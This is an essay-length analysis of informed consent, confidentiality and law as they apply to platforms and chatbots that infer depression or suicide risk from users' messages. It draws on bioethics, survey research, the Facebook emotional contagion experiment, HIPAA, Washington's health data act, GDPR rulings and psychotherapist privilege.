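Beauchamp and Childress break informed consent into seven elements, five of which matter here. The person must be competent to make the decision in question and must act voluntarily, without others controlling her choice. The professional must disclose the relevant information, and the person must understand it. She must also authorise the act, which means permitting it rather than just putting up with it.

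### The intake interview and the terms of service

A psychologist who meets Ruth for an intake interview would notice if she were too confused or too drunk to consent. The network checked her date of birth at most. That probably didn't matter on the day she joined, and low mood alone seldom makes someone incompetent to consent. Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum found in 1995 that about three quarters of patients in hospital with depression did adequately on tests of their ability to decide about treatment. But Ruth accepted the terms years ago, and the company would not notice if she had since become too ill to consent.

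Ruth's consent is also less voluntary with the network than with a psychologist, although the network did not force her. She can turn down one psychologist and see another, but she can refuse the network's terms only by giving up the place where her friends write to her. A free service may set conditions, but assessing her has little to do with why she uses the network, since the company can deliver her messages without knowing whether she is depressed.

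The two differ most in disclosure. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* gives the usual legal test for what to disclose, which is whether a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider it significant when deciding. A reasonable person would surely want to know that a company was checking her for depression. Suppose Ruth's terms say the company analyses content "to improve the service and keep people safe". That may be true, but she would learn almost nothing about the label from it.

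A psychologist can check whether Ruth has understood the assessment by asking her to explain it in her own words. A click gives the company no such evidence, and *Empowering Patient Autonomy* points out that users habitually click through terms without careful thought. Patients also sign many forms without reading them, so the clinic's advantage is smaller than its paperwork suggests and consists mainly of having someone in the room who can answer questions.

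Ruth authorises an assessment when she says yes to the psychologist, but when she clicked "I agree" she was authorising a messaging service. According to *Ethical Decision-Making Guidelines for Mental Health Clinicians*, clinicians also have to treat consent as ongoing and specific to the context, and a client can withdraw it at any time. Ruth cannot withdraw her permission for the depression software without closing her account, and she has no reason to try, because she doesn't know the software exists.

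### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

A Facebook experiment raised the question of whether accepting terms of service counts as consent. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether emotions spread between people without in-person contact. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one such word from a standard list. It then hid some of the positive posts from one group and some of the negative posts from another. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts.

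Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in June 2014 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They wrote that all users had agreed to Facebook's data policy, "constituting informed consent for this research". Journalists then found that the policy had not mentioned research until Facebook added the word four months after the experiment. The journal published an expression of concern that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent or letting participants opt out.

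Even the amended policy would have been a poor basis for consent. Someone who reads that a company uses data for research has not been told that it may try to make her a little sadder to see what she writes.

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer offered a better defence of the experiment, arguing that an ethics board could properly have approved it without full consent because the risk was small and explaining the study in advance would have biased the results. Facebook also decides every day which posts people see, and few users object. This is a reasonable case for waiving consent, but it doesn't support Facebook's claim to have obtained it. Under American research rules, researchers who skip consent should also inform participants afterwards where appropriate, which Facebook could have done with a single message.

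The experiment was milder than what happened to Ruth in one way, because Facebook's software classified posts and the study did not label any user.

### What a message gives away

Better terms of service would fix some of this, but inference itself makes consent harder, however clear the terms are. Ruth knows what she wrote in her messages, but not what they reveal in combination, or that when she sends them counts as evidence. Ford, Curlewis and colleagues (2019), in *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression*, surveyed 183 British social media users, and only 23 percent of those who answered thought that a recent low mood would show in their public activity. Of the 44 who said how much they post when very low, 33 said they post less than usual. Posting less might therefore be a sign of their low mood, and people can hardly consent to share something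 they didn't write.

*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, October 2026) attempts to measure how much a chatbot conversation reveals about the user. The study used 240 profiles from a national American health survey, with equal numbers of people in low, moderate and serious distress. One language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the person in each profile, with instructions to write casually, treat personal details as private and deflect anything that felt too sensitive. Another model, GPT-5.4, played the chatbot without seeing the profile, then read each finished transcript and guessed 21 facts about the person, with up to three guesses per fact. The simulated users sent about 12 messages each.

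On average, the model found enough to guess nine of the 21 facts, or 43 percent. Its first guess was right 76.5 percent of the time, so it recovered 0.43 × 0.765, or about 33 percent, of the average profile. With three guesses it recovered 41 percent. In 239 of the 240 conversations it got at least one of the six most sensitive mental health facts right within three guesses, and in 45 percent it got all six. Longer conversations revealed only slightly more, and the more distressed users revealed no more than the others. In the worst case, the model reconstructed enough about one user that a colleague could probably identify her. She was a 43-year-old married hospital clinician with a child at home, anxiety and depression, who had received counselling in the past year but had since stopped.

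Some of these figures overstate the software's accuracy. One of the six sensitive facts is a distress level with only three possible values, so three guesses will always include the right one. The first guess was right 65 percent of the time. For a yes-or-no fact, such as whether someone is in counselling, a person guessing without having read anything would also often be right.

The simulated users also revealed different facts from real ones. Wang and colleagues compared the simulated transcripts with real counselling sessions and found about the same number of facts in each (9.0 and 9.1). But the simulated users revealed how depressed they were in 86 percent of conversations, compared with 27 percent of real sessions, and their sex in only 25 percent, compared with 86 percent. Wang and colleagues therefore think that they overestimated how much people expose about their mental health and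 underestimated what they expose about everything else.

The study's figures are also hard to apply to the question of consent. The study counts a fact as disclosed whenever the model made a guess about it, so its totals combine what users said outright with what the model inferred. Someone who types "my therapist thinks I should rest" has chosen to mention the therapist. Users lack control only over what the model inferred from what they left unstated, and the totals don't show how much that is.

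Someone who lets others read a message has not agreed to every conclusion that could be drawn from it. In Reynolds (2020), *Psychologists are mining social media posts for mental health research*, Sarah Knowles, a researcher at the University of York, compares social media to a coffee shop. Two friends may discuss their health there in public, but nobody else has a right to sit down, listen in and use what they said.

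Some researchers have accepted this argument. One team built a classifier to help screen for autism, using tweets with the hashtag #ActuallyAutistic, and it worked reasonably well. In an *Addendum* to the study, the team reported deleting the data and the models because it had never obtained explicit consent. The team feared that insurers, colleges or governments might use such models to profile people.

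### Health-related digital autonomy and its critics

In 2021 the medical ethicists Sebastian Laacke, Regina Mueller and Sabine Salloch, with the psychiatrist Georg Schomerus, argued that the usual account of patient autonomy, by Beauchamp and Childress, does not fit software that detects depression from social media. That account was written with patients and research participants in mind, and holds that people act autonomously if they act intentionally, with understanding, and free from controlling influences. A patient at least knows that the encounter is medical. The software finds people before they have any contact with health care, when they do not yet think of themselves as patients and nobody has treated them as such.

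The four proposed an extended concept, "health-related digital autonomy". *Artificial Intelligence, Social Media and Depression. 'Patient' Autonomy Revisited*, a conference abstract from the same year (Mueller, Laacke and colleagues, 2021), described it as covering "the elusive area between social media users and patients". This description fits Ruth's case. She had a say over her messages as a user, and she would have had a say over an assessment as a patient, but the company's label falls between the two, and she has no say over its creation or use.

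In a short reply printed with the proposal in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm called for a right to contest profiling based on social media data. In earlier work on AI in medicine, they had argued that a patient who wants to contest a diagnosis needs information about the data the system uses, the system's possible biases and performance, and the division of labour between the software and the professionals. In the magazine article *CONTESTABLE (AI)*, Ploug likewise suggests that the right to an explanation is met if the explanation lets the person dispute the decision, even if she can't see inside the "black box".

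A right to contest the label would help Ruth more than a longer privacy policy. She could write back that she is taking steroids, and the company could remove the label. But this right only works for people who know they have been labelled, and it applies only after the company has made an inference she might have refused. She would also need someone to believe her. *Detecting your depression with your smartphone?* (Faissner, Kuhn and colleagues, 2024) examines how depression-detecting apps can lead to epistemic injustice, which includes giving people's word less weight than it deserves. If the software labels a woman depressed and she says she is fine, an employee may treat her denial as a symptom.

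Robert Ranisch's reply raised consent fatigue and the role of developers. People who face constant requests for permission stop reading them, so each new request protects them less. *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health*, a review, also notes the paradox that these technologies may offer too few or too many moments for consent. If fatigue is the problem, some of the responsibility has to move from users to developers, who can decide not to infer depression unless they have a use for it that would still be acceptable once explained.

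S. K. Slack asked whether the new concept requires too much for autonomy. The worry is fair, because few patients fully understand a psychological test, yet nobody concludes that their consent is worthless. Ruth could manage with much less than full understanding. One sentence saying that the company looks for signs of depression would leave her better informed than she is now.

Scholz's journal editorial, *AIDD, Autonomy, and Military Ethics*, looked at institutions where autonomy is already compromised. A soldier whose commander recommends a depression-detecting app may not feel free to refuse, however clear the consent form is. The same would apply to employees whose company offers them such an app.

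Ploug later went further, arguing for a new legal right not to be profiled by AI without explicit informed consent, even from publicly available data. In *People Should Have a Right Not to Be Subjected to AI Profiling*, Ploug (2023) rejects two objections raised by the philosopher Sune Holm. One is that people sometimes have reason to prefer social control based on accurate predictions. For example, if a platform is going to steer Ruth towards something anyway, she may want its guess about her to be correct. This objection has some force, but it takes the steering for granted.

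Holm's other objection is that a right people can waive by consenting places an unfair burden on them. The concern is reasonable, since companies could turn the new right into one more box to tick, as with cookie banners. But this is a reason to restrict what companies may ask for, or to make refusing as easy as agreeing, and hardly a reason to let them profile people without asking.

### The right not to know

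Consent protects a person's choice about what others learn, but she may also have a preference about what she learns herself. Under the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine, people are entitled to know any information collected about their health, and others should respect a wish not to be told. The standard example comes from genetics, where most people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and incurable brain disorder, decide against the test that would show whether they will develop it.

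In-Mind's *Diagnosed by AI* describes a hypothetical influencer, Maria, whose platform tells her, without asking first, that software has detected signs of depression in her behaviour. Asking her after the software had detected these signs would be difficult, because a question like "Would you like to know what we have noticed about your mood?" would reveal most of the answer. Genetic counsellors avoid this problem by asking before the test, when neither side knows the result. A platform could likewise ask every user in advance whether they would want to be told.

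The right is weaker for depression than for Huntington's disease, because depression is treatable and Ruth, who already knows how badly she is sleeping, would learn less from the label than from a gene test. The right is stronger where a prediction is unreliable and doctors have little to offer, as with early signs of psychosis. Either way, the right does not permit the company to keep a label that Ruth doesn't want to hear about. If she would rather nobody raised the subject, the company can respect that most simply by not making the inference.

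### What users say they want

Many people are more comfortable with the idea of software detecting depression than with having it analyse their own posts. Ford and colleagues asked participants to assume that the software worked well and that its purpose was to tell people about available services. Sixty percent supported using it to help charities reach people, but only 44 percent would consent to its use on their own posts, and 15 percent would be comfortable if this happened without their explicit consent.

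On a five-point scale where 3 is neutral, participants tended to agree that the software could find people who struggle to seek help (3.6), but they agreed more strongly that it was intrusive (3.8). They were uncomfortable with an algorithm analysing their posts (2.7) and more uncomfortable with a human doing so (2.3), which suggests that human review may not reassure users. Simply knowing about the analysis would not have made them comfortable either (2.7).

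The sample was small, and Ford and colleagues recruited it partly through mental health charities, so 62 percent had experienced depressive symptoms serious enough to consider seeking help. The survey ran in 2018, during the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained millions of Facebook users' data. The Psychologist's *Survey finds that the public wouldn't trust companies to scan social media* (2020) suggests this may have influenced the answers.

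Surveys about other kinds of health data have had different results. *Stakeholders' perceptions of personal health data sharing* reviews studies in which acceptance of sharing without explicit consent was more common than opposition. In a British study, 76 percent were willing to share their data this way and 20 percent were not. In Singapore, 64 percent would share data stripped of identifying details without giving consent for each study. Ruth's label, however, is attached to her account. The Singapore researchers also concluded that who used the data, and for what, influenced trust more than the consent procedure did.

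Platforms seeking consent start with a disadvantage in trust. *Exploring the Views of Young People* asked 1,765 respondents whom they trusted to store and use mental health data for research. About 80 percent found mental health charities very or somewhat trustworthy, and nearly as many said so of the National Health Service, but private companies were among the least trusted. Respondents with a history of self-harm were less likely to call the health service very trustworthy (34 against 49 percent), so the people whom detection is meant to help may be the hardest to persuade. Cox, Ivory and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating acceptance of current and future artificial intelligence systems for suicide prevention*, gave Australians six hypothetical scenarios and found that trust predicted acceptance of both present and more advanced suicide prevention systems, while expected performance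 predicted acceptance only of the present ones.

A good cause does not make up for failing to get consent from the people being assessed. The users of Samaritans Radar had signed up for its alerts, but the people whose tweets it scanned had not agreed to this. Reynolds reports that some of them saw it as an invasion of privacy, and that others feared stalkers would use it to find people when they were most vulnerable. The app lasted only about a week, even with the backing of a suicide prevention charity.

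### Emergencies, incapacity, children and presumed consent

A doctor may treat an unconscious patient without consent when delay would be dangerous and nobody knows of a refusal. This exception covers a response to Ruth if she writes that she has taken the pills. It fits a standing programme badly, because the company scans everyone before any emergency exists. Scanning may have to be in place before an emergency, as a smoke alarm must be in place before a fire. But whoever installs the alarm has time to ask the tenants first, and a company that has run its software for years has also had time to ask its users.

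Impaired capacity is an even weaker justification for not asking. Clinicians judge capacity for one decision at a time, by talking to the person. A company that says it need not ask Ruth because she may be psychotic is relying on the inference it needed her permission to make. If she couldn't decide, someone else would have to decide in her interest, and the company would be a poor choice for that role.

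With minors, clinicians usually seek both a parent's permission and the child's agreement. Many American states let adolescents consent to some counselling on their own, because a teenager who has to tell a parent first may never go. The review *Digital Mental Health for Young People* found it unclear who has to consent to data processing in mental health apps, and what users are consenting to. Even if a parent accepts the terms for a fifteen-year-old, the teenager may still be unwilling to write honestly while being scanned.

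The last exception is presumed consent, the idea that nearly everyone in danger would agree if asked. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare test of this idea. It reports a survey of 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and had turned to AI for comfort or advice. Participants ranked six possible responses to a user who says, "I'm thinking about killing myself, and part of me wants to do it". Three responses kept the conversation going, and three offered crisis resources or handed the user over to a human.

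The researchers subtracted the average rank of the second group from that of the first, so a positive score means a preference for resources or a handover. The score was 1.30 among participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among those with any, and 0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk. People at the highest risk were split about evenly, while those at the lowest risk clearly favoured escalation. A company that asked its average user would therefore misjudge what the users at highest risk prefer.

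Participants often had practical reasons for using AI. About a fifth used it because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One worried that a hospital stay would leave a husband with Alzheimer's disease without care.

In the same survey, 98 percent of the participants to whom a chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support said that it should do so. They also rated crisis detection as important (4.2 out of 5), though slightly below honesty about the limits of privacy (4.3). Opinion was divided on an immediate connection to a human, which 22 percent ranked first and 25 percent ranked last. These answers concerned a hypothetical disclosure, and people might choose differently in a real crisis. Still, the answers suggest that a company can presume users agree to being given a helpline number, but should ask before it involves anyone else.

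### Four ways to ask

Opting in is the closest equivalent to consent in a clinic. It also resembles the explicit consent that European law generally requires for using health data, unless another special ground applies. But an opt-in system misses people who never join. In the earlier example, screening at the middle threshold found 1,350 of 1,500 suicidal users. If only 44 percent of suicidal users had opted in, the share of respondents who said they would consent in the survey by Ford and colleagues, it would have found 594. Real enrolment might be far lower, since agreeing in a survey takes no effort.

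Opting in could also make the software's flags more accurate, because people who expect to need the software are more likely to join. If 1 percent of those who joined were suicidal, instead of 0.15 percent, about 48 percent of the flags would be correct instead of 12 percent.

An opt-out system keeps most users in the programme, because most people leave settings alone. If one suicidal user in ten opted out, the software would still find 1,215. But someone who leaves a setting alone hasn't authorised anything, and may not know the setting exists. An opt-out system is defensible for a helpline notice that nearly everybody accepts, but it is a weak justification for storing a label such as "possible depression".

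A company could also ask for consent at the moment of inference. When Ruth mentions for the third time that she can't sleep, a chatbot could ask whether she wants to talk about what might be behind it, before it names any disorder. Wang and colleagues propose related tools: a cue when a message or combination of messages becomes especially revealing, an end-of-conversation summary of what the user may have exposed, and a mode that limits inference. The summary would need care, since it could reveal what people had preferred not to know. None of these measures can secure consent to the first tentative inference, because the software must make it before asking, but they can secure consent to everything after that, including any record.

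Such prompts should cause most users little consent fatigue. At the middle threshold, the software flags about one user in 88. If it scanned everybody weekly and asked only those it flagged, the average user would see a prompt about once every twenty months. Some users would see far more, particularly those who often write about dark subjects. Knowles also warns that worry about being tagged as at risk may stop people from using social media as an outlet. And someone in crisis is in a poor state to weigh a privacy question.

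Instructions given in advance avoid that last difficulty. Psychiatric patients in many places can write an advance directive while they are well, saying which treatments they accept and whom to call if they become ill. Ruth could likewise tell the network that it may ask about her mood but not record a diagnosis, and that it may write to her sister only if Ruth says she is about to hurt herself. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, for which users name a person beforehand, is a narrow version of this.

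Few people write such instructions without help. In a 2006 trial by Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues, about 61 percent of patients offered a session with a trained facilitator completed a directive, compared with 3 percent of those who received only written information and a referral. A setting buried in a menu would probably do no better than the written information. Instructions also become outdated. In its discussion of digital replicas of people with dementia, *Non-death loss and GenAI* asks whether earlier consent remains valid when the technology can do things the person could not have foreseen. Ruth's permission for software to analyze her writing should not automatically extend to her voice.

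The hardest case is a change of mind. Suppose Ruth writes in March that the company may contact her sister, then tells it not to at two in the morning in November. A psychologist would talk to her before deciding which instruction to follow. The company would have to decide in advance, for all users, whether a cancellation takes effect immediately or after a day or two, and explain this when they sign up.

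## Confidentiality of what is inferred

Whether or not anyone asked for Ruth's consent, the company now holds the messages she wrote and the label "possible depression", which she has never seen. A psychologist would have to keep both confidential. The company's duty to her over the label is less clear, because she never told the company that she was depressed.

### Who can see the label

American psychologists often keep two sets of records. Federal health privacy rules give special protection to session notes stored separately, and sharing them generally requires the patient's written authorisation. The diagnosis goes into the ordinary record with the medicines and appointment times, and the patient's insurer can see what it needs in order to pay. So even in a clinic, the diagnosis is shared more widely than the conversation that led to it, though the patient usually knows this because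 she asked the insurer to pay.

A platform can also keep what it infers about a user for longer than it keeps the conversation. Business Insider reported in early 2019 that Facebook deleted low suicide-risk scores after 30 days but did not answer when asked how long it kept high ones. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, allowed itself to keep conversations flagged for breaking its usage rules for up to two years, and the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven. The American Psychological Association also advises psychologists to keep an adult's records for seven years after treatment ends. But Ruth's next psychologist might need those records to treat her, whereas a label based on three bad weeks gets less accurate with time and no clinician ever uses it.

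In a small practice, the psychologist, a supervisor and perhaps a receptionist can open Ruth's file. At a company, the engineers who maintain the classifier, the reviewers who check its output and their contractors may all be able to see her label. OpenAI's policy in 2025 let authorised staff and service providers read ChatGPT conversations to investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters or, unless the user had opted out, improve its models. OpenAI sets these limits and can change them. A reviewer who gossips about Ruth might be fired but, unlike the psychologist, has no professional licence that could be revoked.

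Clinics don't always keep records safe either. *Part 2* of a report on automation in mental health care describes the theft of patient records from Vastaamo, a company with 25 therapy centres in Finland. In October 2020 about 30,000 people received demands for €200 in bitcoin to stop the publication of what they had told their therapists. A platform's security team may well be better than a clinic's. But Vastaamo's patients knew what they had said and could judge how bad publication would be. If someone stole Ruth's label, she could not judge the harm because she would not know the label existed.

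If the company trains its next classifier on Ruth's messages and a reviewer's verdict on them, both will also influence how the software treats other users. Psychologists learn from their patients too, but they must disguise a patient or get consent before writing about the case. Disguise is harder to guarantee with a language model. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a study of chatbot users, cites research in which clever prompts made models reveal identifying details from their training data.

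A chatbot's memory can cause more ordinary leaks. ChatGPT and some of its competitors can draw on earlier conversations when they answer. If one of them had stored a note that Ruth might be depressed, she could ask about train times while a colleague was looking at her screen and get a reply that began by asking how she was coping. A psychologist who met her in a shop would know not to ask about her sleep, because other people might hear.

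### Why clinicians keep secrets

The usual reason for medical confidentiality, which Celedonia and colleagues also give, is that treatment depends on patients' trust. At first sight, this reason doesn't apply to Ruth. She was not confiding in the company's software, so a promise of secrecy could not have encouraged her to do so, and the software collects its evidence whether or not she trusts it.

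A psychiatrist who tells a golf partner about a patient's affair does wrong even if the patient never finds out and goes on talking freely. This is partly because people would stop confiding in psychiatrists if they knew that psychiatrists did this. People may likewise become more guarded with their friends online once they learn that companies draw conclusions from their messages and pass them on. Those with the most to hide would probably go quiet first, and they include many of the people whom suicide detection is meant to find.

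A duty of confidence can also arise because information is obviously private, whether or not the duty encourages anyone to speak. In a 1988 case about a former spy's memoirs, the English judge Lord Goff gave the example of a private diary dropped in a public place. A passer-by who picks it up can owe the writer a duty of confidence, even though the writer never confided in them. Ruth's company has a weaker excuse than the passer-by, because it deliberately searched her messages for signs of illness.

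This reason also covers wrong labels, because anyone who sees one will think they have learned a secret.

### What American law covers

Americans usually associate medical privacy with the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Whether its privacy rule applies depends mainly on who holds the information, however sensitive it is. According to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the rule covers health plans, clearinghouses that process claims, and health care providers who carry out certain transactions electronically, such as billing. They remain responsible when they use contractors, known as business associates. HHS has no power under this rule over other private businesses, including employers and life insurers.

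The words "possible depression" about Ruth can therefore have legal protection in one place and none in another. If her psychologist writes them and bills electronically, HIPAA applies. If the psychologist takes only cash and sends no electronic claims, HIPAA may not apply, although state law and the ethics code still do. If a hospital hired the social network to screen its patients, the network would become a business associate under HIPAA. But when the network labels Ruth for its own purposes, HIPAA doesn't apply. If she sent the network a copy of her hospital record, HIPAA normally wouldn't protect that copy either.

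The Washington State Legislature passed the *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) to close this gap. It covers information that identifies someone's past, present or future mental health status, including what a company infers from nonhealth information through "algorithms or machine learning". The act treats inferring such data as collecting it, and a company may collect it only with consent for a specified purpose, or as far as necessary to provide something the person has requested. Ruth's network can deliver her messages without the label, so it would probably need her consent, and accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

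*Protecting Washingtonians Personal Health Data and Privacy*, from the Washington State Attorney General's Office, gives the example of a retailer that assigned its customers a "pregnancy prediction score". The score is protected health data, even though the retailer inferred it from ordinary purchases.

The act's other rules resemble a clinic's. Employees may see the data only if they need it for the purpose the person agreed to, or to provide a service they requested. The company generally needs separate consent to share the data, and to sell it needs a signed authorisation that names the buyer and expires after a year. Ruth could ask whether the company held such data, get a list of everyone who had received it, and have it deleted, normally within 45 days, though deletion from backups can take up to six months. Her right to deletion would be stronger than a patient's, because patients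 usually can't make a psychologist destroy a record.

The act also has gaps. It does not cover information that people have made public, so a company might claim that it can freely label someone from their public posts. It also excludes government agencies and people acting as employees. Companies may use health data to deal with fraud, harassment or illegal activity, but the act has no express exception for preventing suicide, which is not a crime. A company that scans everyone's messages for suicidal intent may therefore need their consent. Without consent, it would have to argue that scanning is part of the service they requested or falls under a narrow exemption for public health activities.

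The state attorney general can sue over violations, and so can individuals, but individuals have to show an injury to their business or property. That would be difficult for Ruth if the label had cost her no money.

California's general privacy law treats inferences about a person's "psychological trends" as personal information when a company draws them to build a profile. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people have a right to see such inferences. A Californian in Ruth's position could therefore find the label if she thought to request it.

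### European law and Facebook's suicide detection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, forbids companies from processing data concerning health unless an exception applies. The exception most likely to apply to a platform is explicit consent. Another allows processing to protect someone's vital interests, but only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, so it would not cover routine scanning.

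The EU's top court has interpreted the protected categories broadly. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* describes a 2022 case about a Lithuanian law that required people who received public funds to declare their interests. The authorities published the declarations online, including information about spouses and partners, and a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. According to a law firm's summary, Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, the court held that data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information" have the same special protection.

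The Court of Justice of the EU applied similar reasoning to health in a dispute between two German pharmacists over non-prescription medicines that one of them sold on Amazon. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024) explains that an order for such a medicine is health data because someone can deduce from it what may be wrong with the customer. The deduction only has to be probably right, so the order is health data even though the customer might be buying for somebody else. The seller therefore has to explain how it uses the data and ask for explicit consent.

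After that ruling, a company could hardly defend Ruth's label by pointing to the word "possible". Showing that the label was wrong would not help either. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the court held that the prohibition applies even if the sensitive information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. Enforcement is less certain. *Part 2* notes that the GDPR works only as well as authorities can enforce it, and quotes researchers who think existing rules do not sufficiently protect people from companies that infer information about their health.

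Facebook most likely left the EU out when it expanded its suicide detection in November 2017 because of data protection law. Celedonia and colleagues write that the algorithm is "banned" there because the GDPR requires specific consent for sensitive data. That seems too strong, since the claim rests on press reports and Facebook announced the exclusion six months before the GDPR applied. But the earlier European directive already gave health data special protection, and the company knew that stricter rules were coming. Consent would also have been awkward to arrange, because the software also read friends' comments, which the poster's permission would not have covered.

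Some of the technology reached Europe later. In November 2020 Instagram, which Facebook owned, introduced software in the EU that finds posts about suicide and self-harm and removes them or makes them less visible. This protects other users from distressing posts, but unlike the version used elsewhere, the software did not send posts to reviewers who could offer the post's author help or contact the emergency services. Meta, Facebook's parent company, does not appear to have announced since then that it has brought the full system to the EU.

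The law may change. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2025), a draft of the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's plan to simplify its data rules, leaked in November 2025 and would have given special protection only to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive characteristic. A mental health label inferred from sleepless nights might then have lost that protection. The Commission left this change out of the proposal it published on 19 November but proposed new exceptions, including one that would let sensitive data remain in an AI system if removing them would be disproportionate. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the new exceptions would weaken protection of both explicit and inferred sensitive data.

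The EU's national governments agreed on their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and make AI training easier, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament was much further from agreement that month (Ströbele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026). *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, attributes a pause in the Parliament's talks to a split within its largest group. The existing rules still apply to inferences like Ruth's until the Parliament and the governments agree on a text.

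### Insurers, employers and border officials

Advertisers pay for access to people like Ruth, but insurers, employers and border officials can refuse her things she needs. American health insurers generally may not charge people more because they have been depressed, but life insurers may ask about it, and applicants usually sign a form that lets the insurer obtain their medical records. A therapist's diagnosis can therefore reach an insurer without anyone breaking a confidence. *Part 2* mentions a woman who had used mental health services over sexual abuse she suffered as a child in the 1980s. Because she had used those services, the insurer MLC excluded her from mental health cover in life insurance. She at least knew what was in her records, but if an insurer bought a prediction about Ruth, as in Marks's example, Ruth might never learn why her premium had gone up.

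American disability law limits what employers may ask about health. It also protects people an employer wrongly believes are disabled, unless the supposed condition is both minor and short-lived. So Ruth could have a claim even if the label was mistaken, but she would first have to find out that the employer had seen it. An employer that rejects someone because of a background report from an outside firm generally has to tell that person so. That rule does not cover conclusions an employer draws from its own staff's messages.

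The best-documented border case involved police records. In 2017, American border officials were refusing entry to Canadians with a history of psychiatric hospital stays, particularly after suicide attempts. *Part 2* explains that the Toronto police had collected mental health information unrelated to any crime and shared it with several government agencies, and that it eventually reached the American border service. Canada's privacy commissioner found the complaints well-founded.

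Nobody appears to have documented a border refusal based on a platform's own inference, but the Canadian case suggests how one could happen without a hacker or a data broker. If a platform reports a suicidal user to the police, the police may make a record, and the platform will have no control over who reads it.

### What users believe protects them

In August and September 2024, Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. Seven believed that HIPAA or similar rules protected these conversations. One woman had always signed confidentiality documents with her therapists and assumed that ChatGPT's equivalent was in "what I click to agree and submit". Seventeen had only vague ideas of how companies might store or use what they wrote, and thirteen said they never read privacy policies.

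Despite these misunderstandings, thirteen participants worried that their conversations might reach employers, insurers or other third parties. Ten took precautions, mostly by leaving out details that could identify them. A woman in her late sixties or early seventies asked the chatbot to treat her problems as those of a 65-year-old character in a book. This may have made her feel safer, but the company could still attach an inference to her account. The fictional framing would also make her harder to help, because safety software is already poor at telling fiction from real distress.

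For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United Kingdom with mental health conditions and found that they also often took responsibility for protecting their own privacy. Both studies are small, and Kwesi and colleagues recruited through an online research panel, so seven in 21 is not a reliable estimate for all users. But the mistake is evidently easy to make, even for people who have seen therapists.

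Researchers who build detection systems have paid little attention to the law. Gooding and Kariotis, in *Ethics and Law in Research on Algorithmic and Data-Driven Technology*, reviewed 132 studies of mental health algorithms, 53 of them about social media. None discussed legal issues in depth, though seven mentioned them in passing.

### Courts and the psychotherapist's privilege

A duty of confidentiality does not by itself stop a court from demanding a therapist's notes. The patient also needs a privilege, which is a right to keep certain evidence out of court. The United States Supreme Court recognised one for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, had shot a man dead, and his family sued. After the shooting, she attended about 50 counselling sessions with a licensed clinical social worker, and the family wanted the notes. Redmond and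 the social worker refused to hand them over, so the trial judge told the jury it could presume the notes would have hurt her case. The jury awarded the family $545,000.

The Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the notes were privileged. The majority reasoned that patients will not speak freely if an opponent may later read their words to a jury. Recognising the privilege loses courts little evidence, because patients would probably not say such things without it. The majority also refused to let judges weigh the need for the notes case by case, since patients could not rely on a privilege that a judge might later set aside. The privilege has exceptions. For example, patients usually lose it if they make their own mental state an issue in a lawsuit.

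*Jaffee* protects confidential communications with a licensed psychotherapist during diagnosis or treatment. A chatbot has no licence, and the company that runs it can usually read the conversation. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York, Jed Rakoff, rejected a claim of attorney–client privilege on similar grounds. A fraud defendant had used Claude to prepare his defence. Rakoff ruled against him partly because Claude is not a lawyer and partly because Anthropic's privacy policy gave him no reasonable expectation of confidentiality.

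Courts can already demand chatbot conversations in very large numbers. In the copyright case that the New York Times and others brought against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep conversations that users had deleted. The court later made OpenAI hand over 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, even though the users had no part in the dispute.

Ruth's label raises a further problem because the company created it and she never communicated it to anyone. American law generally stops private litigants from getting the content of her messages directly from the network, and police usually need a warrant for it. Other account records have weaker protection. Under the relevant statute, content includes information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a message, which should cover a label drawn from Ruth's words but less clearly covers one drawn from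 the hours at which she wrote. A court might therefore be able to obtain the company's conclusion about her more easily than the messages behind it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in July 2025 that conversations with AI should have a privilege like the one for therapists. The reasoning in *Jaffee* supports this to some extent, because people who fear disclosure hold back, as ten of Kwesi and colleagues' participants did. Another consideration is fairness, because the present rule gives a privilege to people who can pay a therapist but not to those who tell a chatbot the same things. About half of the participants described professional care as unaffordable or otherwise out of reach.

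Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in *Jaffee*, argued that most people would miss their mother's advice more than a psychotherapist's, yet no privilege covers talking to one's mother. His objection applies even more strongly to chatbots. A court can make Ruth's friends testify about what she wrote to them, and it would be strange to protect what she told a chatbot more strictly.

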